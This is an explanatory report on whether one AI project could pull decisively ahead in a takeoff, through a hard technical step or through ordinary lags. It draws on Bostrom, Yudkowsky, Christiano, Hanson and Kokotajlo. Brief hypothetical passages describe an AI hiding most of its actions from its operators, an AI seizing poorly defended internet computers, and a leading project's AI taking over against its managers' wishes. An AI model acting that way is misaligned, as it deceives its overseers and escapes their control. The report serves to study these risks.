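# Whether one AI project would pull decisively ahead because of hard technical steps or because of natural lags between projects

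## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Suppose two AI projects are six months apart when AI systems begin to do most of the research that improves AI. Does the leading project come to dominate its rival and everyone else, and if so, why? People who write about advanced AI have argued over versions of this question since the late 2000s. A project here means a company, state programme or alliance that develops AI under single leadership and shares its results internally.

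Those who expect a single winner tend to give one of two explanations. On the hard-step model, a project wins by solving one technical problem. The solution brings a large jump in ability, and rivals cannot soon find or copy it. A six-month head start helps, but the project in second place might still solve the problem first.

On the natural-lag model, a project can pull decisively ahead without a special discovery. Projects always trail one another by some months because they differ in staff, money, computing power, choices and luck. If AI improves fast enough during those months, an ordinary head start becomes an overwhelming lead.

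### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, lists his categories. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

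If one project is six months ahead of another and takeoff lasts a week, the first finishes takeoff before the second begins. If takeoff lasts thirty years, the six-month lag is only a sixtieth of that time, and the two projects go through takeoff nearly together. The moderate case is harder to judge because the lag and the takeoff are of similar length.

People use "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean different things, so it is safer to give a length of time. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen competing definitions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is fast by economists' standards. Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are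 created equal*, writing that even on the "slow" view, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within a matter of years.

Bostrom's account of what sets the speed is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to make the system smarter by a given amount. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After the point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the system's further improvement comes from the system itself, so optimisation power grows with the system's ability.

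Grace uses Google to illustrate how far most technology is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives slightly sooner. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees now do themselves, the same 10% improvement might make the employees close to 10% more productive, and the feedback would start to matter. A project whose AI does most of its AI research is at or near this point.

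Both models fit into the ratio. A hard step is a sudden fall in recalcitrance for only one project. Bostrom allows for this when he suggests, in Grace's summary, that recalcitrance could be very low if a last key insight arrives when much else is ready. With a natural lag, both projects have the same history of effort and difficulty, but one started later. Bostrom also allows for this in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he says that steep growth after crossover makes it more likely that the leader gains a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". So he belongs to neither camp, and the models are best treated as two causes that could operate together.

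### What it means to be ahead

The lag between two projects is a distance in time: how long the follower needs to reach the place where the leader is now. The capability gap is the distance between them in ability at one moment. The two can behave quite differently, and Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) has a good everyday example. (Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster, later an author of the *AI 2027* scenario.)

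Two identical cars accelerate up the on-ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. At 5 metres a second, a three-second lag is 15 metres, and at 30 metres a second it is 90 metres. The second car is still three seconds behind, but the distance between the cars is six times as large.

Road distance stands for the capability gap and the three seconds for the lag. If AI progress speeds up tenfold for both projects and the lag stays at six months, the capability gap grows tenfold. As an extreme case, Cotra suggests that on a fast-takeoff view, a six-month lead in AI could translate into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. The lag may not stay at six months, though, and much depends on whether it does.

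Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to others through publication, hiring, imitation, leaks or theft, can shorten the lag. A current example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close to American ones partly because of large-scale distillation and partly because of loopholes in export controls on computing hardware. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it has a stake in this explanation, but the mechanism is real. Diffusion also matters for the hard-step model, because a step that rivals can copy within weeks does not count as hard.

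Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, which a participant in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) quotes as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. How large a lead this takes depends on how strong everyone else is. *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023), an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A capability gap therefore has no fixed military or political value, and turning one into control takes further steps that depend on what the others can do to defend themselves.

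An outcome is unipolar if one project or AI system ends up able to dictate to all the others, and multipolar if several remain strong enough that none can dictate to the rest. In a 2023 draft, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity, because under a single dominant AI our safety would depend on whether that one system's goals suit us. A commenter on Barnett's post worries most about competition between several systems, since it could reward whatever wins and leave little for humans.

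### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about takeoff often treat four separate questions as one: how fast takeoff is, whether progress jumps, whether one project gets far ahead of the rest, and whether that project uses its lead.

Grace calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what the past trend predicted, and she measures its size by how many years of progress at the old rate would have brought the same improvement. Progress can be extremely fast without any such jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. In the forecast it reviews, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with significantly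 superhuman systems within a year after that.

A jump in ability doesn't always give one project a lead. If the discoverer of a breakthrough publishes it at once, ability jumps everywhere and no project gains much on the others. A lead can also grow without any jump, as the distance between the cars on the ramp does.

Having a lead is different from using it. Kokotajlo stresses in his review that a holder of decisive strategic advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to take over, or might try and fail through bad luck. The holder could also be an AI. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo is less worried that a company's managers will seize the world than that the leading project's AI will do so against their wishes. A project that kept its AI under control might hold back, and perhaps use its position to help the United Nations enforce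 a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

The answers to these questions combine quite freely. The table is adapted from one in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, with speed added. It leaves out how the lead is used, which depends on the motives of whoever holds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long written about the dangers of AI, and Robin Hanson is an economist who debated him on the question this report covers.

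| | How fast is takeoff? | Does progress jump? | Does one project get far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extremely fast at the end, with little economic sign beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | No | No, at least among companies |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution (assumed for argument) | No | Possibly, with a chance of 30% or more |
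| Hanson | World output could come to double within months | No | No |

In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky says he expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He does not deny that a slightly worse system will have existed earlier. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost doing so an hour earlier. He expects a jump in what the technology can do to the world, though the underlying engineering may look smooth to a historian.

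Christiano's "no" also has limits. Kokotajlo quotes him as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubts that something as small as a company could do it. In a 2014 comment on Grace's reading group, he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. So part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether a jump will come, and much less of it is about what would follow if one did.

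Kokotajlo's row matters most for the natural-lag model because it pairs smooth progress with a possible single winner. The wiki's compiler finds that pairing "a little weird", because a project with a decisive advantage but no large lead in AI could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. Some of the oddness comes from the wiki's definition of a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which mixes the size of the lead with the question of whether progress jumps. If those two are separated, the pairing is coherent, since the leader's capability gap can grow smoothly until it is very large.

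Kokotajlo had decided by 2021 that he made a serious mistake in his 2019 argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He came to see a strong force against any single project winning when many projects share in the progress. He still thought one project could win if, say, 30% of the strategically relevant research took place inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

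### Why the cause matters

Whether a hard step or a lag would put one project decisively ahead matters to anyone trying to predict the outcome. If it is a hard step, the present ranking of projects is weak evidence about the winner, and it is more useful to watch for secrecy and breakthroughs, such as a laboratory that stops publishing or a result that well-funded rivals fail to reproduce. If it is a lag, the ranking is much better evidence, and the numbers to watch are the length of the lead and the speed of takeoff.

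Governments can also misdirect their effort. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study of when early leads in AI last, warns that those who misdiagnose the situation will either overreact to leads that would have faded or miss the conditions under which leads become durable. Anthropic's paper frames the race in terms of lags, proposing that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The value of such a lead depends on how fast AI is improving by then, and could be much lower than it appears if a Chinese project were the one to find a hard step.

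Kokotajlo's more recent proposal includes a remedy for each cause. As summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a deal between the United States and China would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. A slower takeoff reduces the advantage a leader gets from any given lag. The deal would also require projects to publish the architectures and training methods in use at their frontier training data centres, which would make it difficult for one project to keep a hard step to itself. Neither measure is a good substitute for the other. A project that alone had solved a hard step could stay ahead through a slow takeoff, and a rival that fully knew the leader's methods might still lack the computers to use them.

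## The argument that one hard step decides the outcome

The hard-step model comes down to three premises:

- Threshold: an AI system's ability depends on some technical step that contributes little until it is complete.
- Jump: completing the step makes the system far more capable in a short time.
- Exclusivity: no rival solves or copies the step before the first project has used its advantage.

A project needs all three to win this way, because a step that rivals soon share gives nobody much of a lead. The best-known arguments, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, are mostly about thresholds and jumps, so the claim of exclusivity needs separate support.

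### Progress that does not show in the results

Bostrom gives the simplest case in *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, human-level AI arrives late because one key insight takes programmers a long time to find, and by then everything else the system needs is in place. The AI might then go "from below to radically above human level" without passing through the intermediate stages. Even people working on the project could think success was decades away until the day they saw it was close.

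The size of the jump depends partly on the unused resources that have built up in the meantime, which Bostrom calls an overhang. There may be enough spare computing power to run huge numbers of copies of the new system at high speed. Everything people have written is another such resource. In one of his examples, a system learns to read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed, and finishes the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

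A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raises a good objection to both, asking why a project with an AI that reads so fast wouldn't have let it read most of the internet before it reached human level, and why the project wasn't already using extra computers if they are cheap and useful. The commenter was right about reading. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet when the models were still far below human level, so a final insight would no longer give an AI the benefit of all that text at once.

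The role of spare hardware is less settled, but Bostrom notes that it depends on how much hardware a project starts with. A million dollars could multiply the computing power behind a program on a PC by thousands, while a program that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. Another participant suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use such resources until some breakthrough, but conceded that the breakthrough itself would then need explaining.

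Bostrom's other main example is about hidden progress. An AI has two subsystems, one using specialised techniques and the other a general reasoner, and it always uses the better answer. Suppose the specialised subsystem scores 50 on some scale, while the general one starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. For four months the AI scores 50, and the work on the general subsystem seems to achieve nothing. From the fifth month the AI's score rises by 10 points a month, though the programmers are working no harder than before.

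With these numbers, the system's performance never jumps. It is flat at first, then rises by 10 points a month, the same rate at which the general part was improving all along. So the example supports a threshold, but it supports a jump only if the general part is improving very quickly. In another comment under *Superintelligence 6*, a reader similarly objects that the example shows how people might mistake easy progress for hard, not that progress becomes easy. The reader thinks only the key-insight case shows progress becoming easy, and adds that such insights rarely arrive late on a large scale and have no special connection with intelligence.

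Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky's point that a village idiot and Einstein seem far apart to people but are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI improving steadily would therefore seem merely stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in a month or so. The same objection applies here, because the argument gives a reason to expect surprise but no reason to think that only one project would build such an AI.

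A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay about takeoff speeds suggested a more concrete kind of hard step, a crucial subproblem that everyone has been solving with a needlessly slow type of algorithm. In sorting, for example, a simple method that compares every item in a list with every other takes about n² operations for n items, while a good method takes about n log n. For a million items, that is about a trillion operations versus 20 million, a factor of 50,000.

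Christiano asked for cases where something like this had significant economic impact. He knew of none, and said that even one would make him a bit more sympathetic to fast takeoff. The commenter could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field. Another difficulty for the hard-step model is that a new algorithm may fit on a page, so a rival who gets that page has the whole step.

### From chimpanzees to humans

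Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence has thresholds is the human species. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains the argument by counting neurons. The number roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made no great difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI is similar, most increases in model size will bring modest gains, and one will bring an enormous gain.

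The article also converts the evolutionary timescale to AI's. The intermediate steps between chimpanzees and humans took about seven million years, or 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about a year. The comparison illustrates how briefly an AI might stay at the chimpanzee stage, but the article calls it forced, and nothing links the two timescales.

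Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and a chimpanzee gets little benefit from being slightly better at science. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but for a long time nothing favoured those changes. The article compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions overnight. Companies that care about profit don't miss such an easy gain for years, and AI developers care a great deal about making their systems useful.

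In his 2021 answer, Yudkowsky partly accepts this, agreeing that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality on purpose. But he thinks Christiano has missed the main lesson. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later build nuclear plants. Natural selection works by adding a few genes at a time. So he concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a great many fields at once, and that similar changes may exist for AI designs.

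This is decent evidence that such thresholds can exist, but it doesn't show when AI developers will reach one. Christiano expects general ability to appear early, in weak systems, because it is so useful that developers will accept other drawbacks to get it. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true" but denies that it guarantees years of gradual change afterwards, since developers might put a hundred times more computing power into the first promising result. But if developers cross the threshold early, much of the later gain comes from scaling up, which rivals with enough computers can also do.

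*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, partly by questioning whether developers will pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. Its author still made only a small update towards very fast takeoff. A commenter answered that Christiano's point holds even if developers are no cleverer than evolution, as long as they keep judging their systems by usefulness, because they will then pick up useful changes as they go.

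Differences between people are harder for Christiano to explain. The mathematician John von Neumann was far better at technical work than most people, though his brain was roughly ordinary in size. Christiano said his reply still applied, but less strongly, since evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability among humans than among chimpanzees. He then compared going from an average person to von Neumann with making a car 50% faster, which would take about eight years, judging by the history of the land speed record. Information technology improves perhaps ten times as quickly, which would reduce the time to less than a year. He admitted that the analogy seemed to undermine his own point.

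The evolutionary analogy is weakest as evidence that one project could keep a hard step to itself. Other apes could not copy human genes, but AI researchers read each other's papers and change employers. Hanson made a similar comparison in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He wrote that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but that farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily by then.

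### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's broader argument against a threshold is that worse versions of things are easier to build. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, and it will have nearly as large an effect on the world. So the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

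He also puts this in terms of money. If a project can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world, to collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to military advantage. If the leader's system would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less, sooner, on a system that gave it a fairly large military advantage, and used that to take what the leader had.

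Christiano doesn't treat the argument as conclusive. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in history. In a later discussion, he gave about a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by his own measure, which is based on world output, and a 10–20% chance of something like the more extreme world Yudkowsky describes.

The two debated in writing on a Discord server on 14 September 2021, according to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*. Yudkowsky responded to the essay almost line by line. He agreed that a slightly worse system will have existed first, but denied that this has to matter. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. As an example, he said that no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

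Even where ability grows smoothly, its effects may not. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It would wait to avoid getting caught, but a slightly better one that could hide everything would act. Institutions can delay other effects. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the delay is in getting the vaccine approved and into use. For reasons like these, he thinks precursors to a world-changing AI might have little effect on the economy.

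Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or grows depending on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. He compares averages of 0.999 and 1.001. If a reaction starts with 1,000 fissions, the expected number after 10,000 generations is about 0.05 at 0.999 and about 22 million at 1.001, even though the two reactors' designs would look almost identical. He expects AI that improves itself to behave the same way, with gains that die out below some level of ability and compound above it.

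Christiano replied that we should measure how fast the whole field advances, with humans and AI working together. In his account, AI at some point doubles the speed of AI research. Doubling it again might take six more months, then three, and so on. AI would take over most of the work when it was about as good at it as people. He saw no reason why it should overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

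Progress in his example is fast. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds twelve. So the two men could agree that runaway progress eventually happens and still disagree about the threshold, because on Christiano's account everyone sees the runaway progress coming.

The reactor analogy is also a poor argument for a single winner unless something keeps rivals below the threshold. Suppose two projects each raise their factor by 0.01 a month, and one has reached 0.99 when the other is at 0.96. The leader reaches 1 after one month and its rival after four, so the gap is still three months. If three months is decisive, the cause is an ordinary lag combined with very fast growth, which is the natural-lag model.

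Christiano and Yudkowsky did not agree on a good test of their views. Christiano offered bets about 2025, but Yudkowsky said his more confident views were about what happens once takeoff is well under way, when a bet would be of little use. Christiano did predict that poor but gradually improving coding assistants would speed up programming considerably before anything drastic happened. Assistants have since become that useful, but Yudkowsky had also said it sounded reasonable to expect systems that could write simple games and solve protein folding before anything drastic. The progress in coding assistants fits Christiano's view better but doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's.

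Yudkowsky and Christiano also used historical comparisons. Yudkowsky favoured the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb, while Christiano favoured the Industrial Revolution and chess programs. Astral Codex Ten's article warns that there are enough comparisons to support almost any conclusion. Christiano persuaded its author that the chimpanzee example shouldn't carry much weight. That seems right for predicting the course of AI, though the example still shows that a small change in design can have very large effects.

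### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson doubts that single steps matter so much in any technology. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to make still better ones, and keep them all to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

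The closest real case Hanson can find is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text. Few groups have understood so early what was coming, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts the team would have done much better even if it had been able to demonstrate modern tools from the future. He thinks most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

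Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He lists "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, among the things that explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. The distinction is reasonable, because Engelbart's tools helped people who still had to do the thinking themselves. An AI that does AI research would remove that limit, which is a reason to expect faster progress, but that progress could still consist of thousands of small gains.

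Hanson uses citations to test whether a few big discoveries account for most progress. If they did, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress is not lumpy in any field by this measure, and that research on innovation also finds mostly small advances with an occasional bigger one. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he accepts that a team that made a big enough discovery might jump far ahead of the others. He says that evidence that citations in recent machine learning are much lumpier than in other fields could change his mind.

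He deserves credit for naming a test, but citations are a rough measure of what he wants to know. A commenter on the post pointed out that academics produce most citations, while companies and armed forces have strong reasons to keep their most important advances secret. A hard step kept inside one project wouldn't appear in the figures. A final step also might not attract more citations than the work it completed, even if nothing worked without it. The data are evidence against the idea that published research usually advances by a few giant steps, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one such step remains. Direct counts of past technological jumps would be better evidence, as would the record of jumps in recent AI.

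Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) treats the scenario as a combination of three rare things: a very lumpy advance, a technology that broadly improves abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. As an illustration, if each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A commenter replied that the first two probably go together, since a system able to improve itself would also bring fast and perhaps lumpy progress. If they always did, the chance would be one in a hundred, because long secrecy would still be a separate requirement.

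### How long until a second project has the step

How long the first project to solve the step stays ahead depends heavily on whether others can copy its solution. Suppose they can't, and five projects work on the step independently, each with a 10% chance per year of solving it (treated as a constant rate of 0.1 a year). Their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. The first solution therefore takes 1/(5 × 0.1) = 2 years on average. The average wait for one of the other four to solve it is then another 1/(4 × 0.1) = 2.5 years, which could well be a decisive lead.

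Now suppose that seeing the step done lets each rival copy it at a rate of 2 a year, or in about six months on average. Each rival can still find the step independently, so its total rate is 2.1 a year. The average wait for a second project becomes 1/(4 × 2.1) years, or about six weeks. The expected lead is now about a twentieth of what it was, even though the step is as hard to discover as before.

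The lead can vary widely around its average, so it helps to know how likely the first project is to remain the only one with the step for a given time. If the rivals acquire the step at a combined rate of R a year, the chance that none of them has it after t years is e^(−Rt). The middle column adds copying at a slow rate of 0.2 a year for each rival, which gives an average lead of ten months.

| Time the first project needs | Chance of no second solver: no copying | Copying takes a rival 5 years on average | Copying takes a rival 6 months on average |
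|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 98% | 85% |
| 1 month | 97% | 90% | 50% |
| 6 months | 82% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 67% | 30% | 0.02% |

The winner's lead also depends on the number of rivals. Without copying, a second solution would take ten years on average with one rival and six months with twenty. Hanson also lists the number of competitors as a factor in the winner's margin. With more competitors, the best is less far ahead of the second best.

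All these rates are invented, and assuming they stay constant favors the hard-step model. In Bostrom's key-insight case, the insight arrives when much else is ready, and much of that, such as faster chips and published results, is available to everyone. If those conditions raised every project's rate of solving the step to 1 a year, the average wait for a second solver would be 1/(4 × 1) years, or three months, even without copying.

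Heavy spending may have a similar effect. Christiano expected that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, a leader would be competing with an industry that had put trillions into research. He thinks a technology is easier to improve when people haven't yet spent much on it. If so, large steps that only one project could find should become rarer as spending grows.

The model therefore requires a step that is hard both to find and to copy, but these two properties tend to conflict. A single key insight can produce a sudden jump, but one departing employee could explain it to a rival in an afternoon. Know-how spread across hundreds of people is much harder to take. Yudkowsky describes AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program, as many separate tricks that only DeepMind knew how to combine. A lead built on many tricks may last, but it resembles Hanson's accumulation of small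 gains more than one missing insight.

Secrecy could protect even a simple insight, especially if rivals don't learn that anyone has found it and so keep searching at their old rate. Bostrom thinks such secrecy is possible in a takeoff lasting months or years, with the project known only to a few insiders, as in a covert military programme. He also expects that if governments took the prospect of a takeoff seriously, intelligence agencies would watch the most promising private projects, and a state could nationalise one or shut it down.

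A leader could also act so quickly that copying doesn't matter. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. A rival that copied the design a month later would find the computers already taken. On the figures above, even with fast copying, a project that needs only a week has an 85% chance of finishing before anyone else has the step. The chance falls to 1.5% if it needs six months.

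## The argument that ordinary lags are enough

If no hard step exists, or every project solves it at about the same time, one project could still win by being earlier than the rest. Bostrom makes this argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he compares the lag between projects with the length of takeoff. He thinks two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, while several are highly likely to go through a slow one at the same time. In a moderate takeoff, he thinks either could easily happen.

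Bostrom concludes from past races for weapons and spacecraft that the leader in a strategically important technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. That lag is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

### Why projects do not arrive together

Bostrom thinks globalisation and better surveillance may shorten lags, but he doubts lags can disappear unless projects deliberately coordinate. Some projects will have better researchers, managers or equipment, and some will happen to find better ideas. If two projects bet on different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

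A participant in Grace's reading group doubted this last point, asking why a government that got hold of a rival's code couldn't run it at once or pay a team to work out how it functions. Others replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. So the delay depends heavily on what the follower gets, since a working system saves much more time than a rumour that the leader has changed direction.

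Bostrom notes that if projects' finishing times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected gap between the first two shrinks very slowly as the number of projects grows. If the standard deviation is 12 months, the average gap is 13.5 months with two projects, 8 with five, 5.5 with twenty and a little over 4 with a hundred. Bostrom adds that any one technological goal rarely has more than a handful of serious competitors.

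These figures treat the projects as independent, but all of them buy similar chips and read many of the same papers. If three quarters of the variance in finishing times came from causes that affect every project equally, all the gaps would halve. They would still be months long, so Bostrom's main claim holds, but the shorter lag could matter in a takeoff of moderate length.

### Bostrom's one-year case

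Bostrom illustrates the moderate case with a year-long takeoff. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before its nearest rival.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Six months short of human level |
| 6 | Six months into takeoff | Reaches human level |
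| 9 | Reaches crossover | Three months into takeoff |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Six months into takeoff |
| 15 | Three months past it | Reaches crossover |
| 18 | Six months past it | Reaches strong superintelligence |

Although both projects are in takeoff between months 6 and 12, the leader has strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling the competing projects.

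The leader finishes before the follower reaches crossover whenever the lag is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence, which is three months in this case. The length of the whole takeoff does not matter, so a six-month lag would have the same result if reaching crossover took nine years instead of nine months. With a two-month lag, the follower would be a month past crossover when the leader finished, and the outcome would be much less clear.

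Bostrom's case leaves out any help the follower gets from the leader. The follower still needs nine months to reach crossover, even though a rival has just shown that it is possible and may have revealed something about how to do it. The case also assumes that three months is long enough to disable a project whose AI is already better than human. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions this kind of assumption, arguing that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with today's AI, but not over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind.

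### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

The arithmetic behind Bostrom's case is simple if the follower repeats the leader's path exactly. A follower that is L months behind has the ability the leader had L months ago. If ability doubles every D months, the leader's ability divided by the follower's is therefore 2^(L/D). With a lag of three months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's ability relative to the follower's |
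|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

Each ratio stays fixed as long as the doubling time does, and grows only if the doubling time shortens. People often say that compounding growth is enough to make a lead insurmountable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out a version of this view, in which progress compounds exponentially once AI systems do the research that improves AI, and whoever gets there first can turn a small lead into one that nobody can overcome. Under steady exponential growth, the absolute difference between the projects does grow, but the leader stays ahead by the same factor and the follower stays the same number of months behind.

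Suppose instead that ability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date when the formula gives infinite ability. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's example. The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t), where L is the lag. With the same three-month lag, the ratio is 1.25 when T is twelve months away, 2 at three months, 4 at one month and about 14 at one week.

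In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates a similar curve. People's efforts double the system's ability every 18 months until crossover, the point at which the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined. Its contribution then grows in proportion to its ability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability reaches a thousand times its crossover level just under 18 months after crossover.

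If a follower is on the same curve but three months behind, the leader is only about 12% ahead when it reaches crossover. By the time the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower has reached eight times that level. The two projects' discoveries differ only in what the leader learned by being three months further along.

Real growth can't follow such a curve to infinity, and Bostrom says his curve would flatten as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. The ratio would then shrink as the follower caught up. So a fixed lag of three months gives the leader about three months in which its advantage could be enormous. To win, it has to use that time to stop the follower from catching up.

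The arithmetic is good evidence that a lead can grow without a hard technical step. It can't show how large the lead must be to be decisive, because the military value of a capability gap varies.

### Kokotajlo's case for a winner without a fast takeoff

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued that an ordinary lead could be enough for one AI project to pull decisively ahead, even in the gradual takeoff that many people thought would prevent a single winner. He borrowed Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued from history that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. The same amount of change would take three years at 10 times the pace and about four months at 100 times. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so he concluded that an AI project might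 well have a large enough one.

The usual objection is that no project could get so far ahead unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use the ideas it has hoarded and all published ideas.

Suppose 1,000 ideas have been published, the leading project has kept another 100 secret, and its nearest rival has kept another 10 secret. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010. The rest of the world may be discovering many more ideas than the leader, but the leader can also use any that are published. If a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, the leader makes discoveries about 9% faster than its rival. Its lead in ideas grows as long as it keeps its own discoveries secret.

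Kokotajlo expected secrecy to be feasible because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't speed up 10 to 100 times along with AI research. He also thought that investors or governments would fund a leading project for several years without a profit. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing early in takeoff, when one is a year ahead of the next. Leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of takeoff, but he estimated that six months would then bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution.

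Those last figures look too high. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months are worth 5 to 50 years. The pace would have to be about 60 times as fast for a six-month lead to be worth the 30 years he started from. The argument can still work near the top of Christiano's range, but at the bottom the leader would have to keep its full three-year lead.

Christiano objected that a leading project would fall behind if it sold nothing, because it would have less to spend on computers. Companies let others use their inventions because they get paid, and they use the money to develop more. Rapid economic growth would make the leader fall behind faster. If the economy doubled every year, a backer whose wealth stayed the same would have only an eighth of its original share of the economy after three years.

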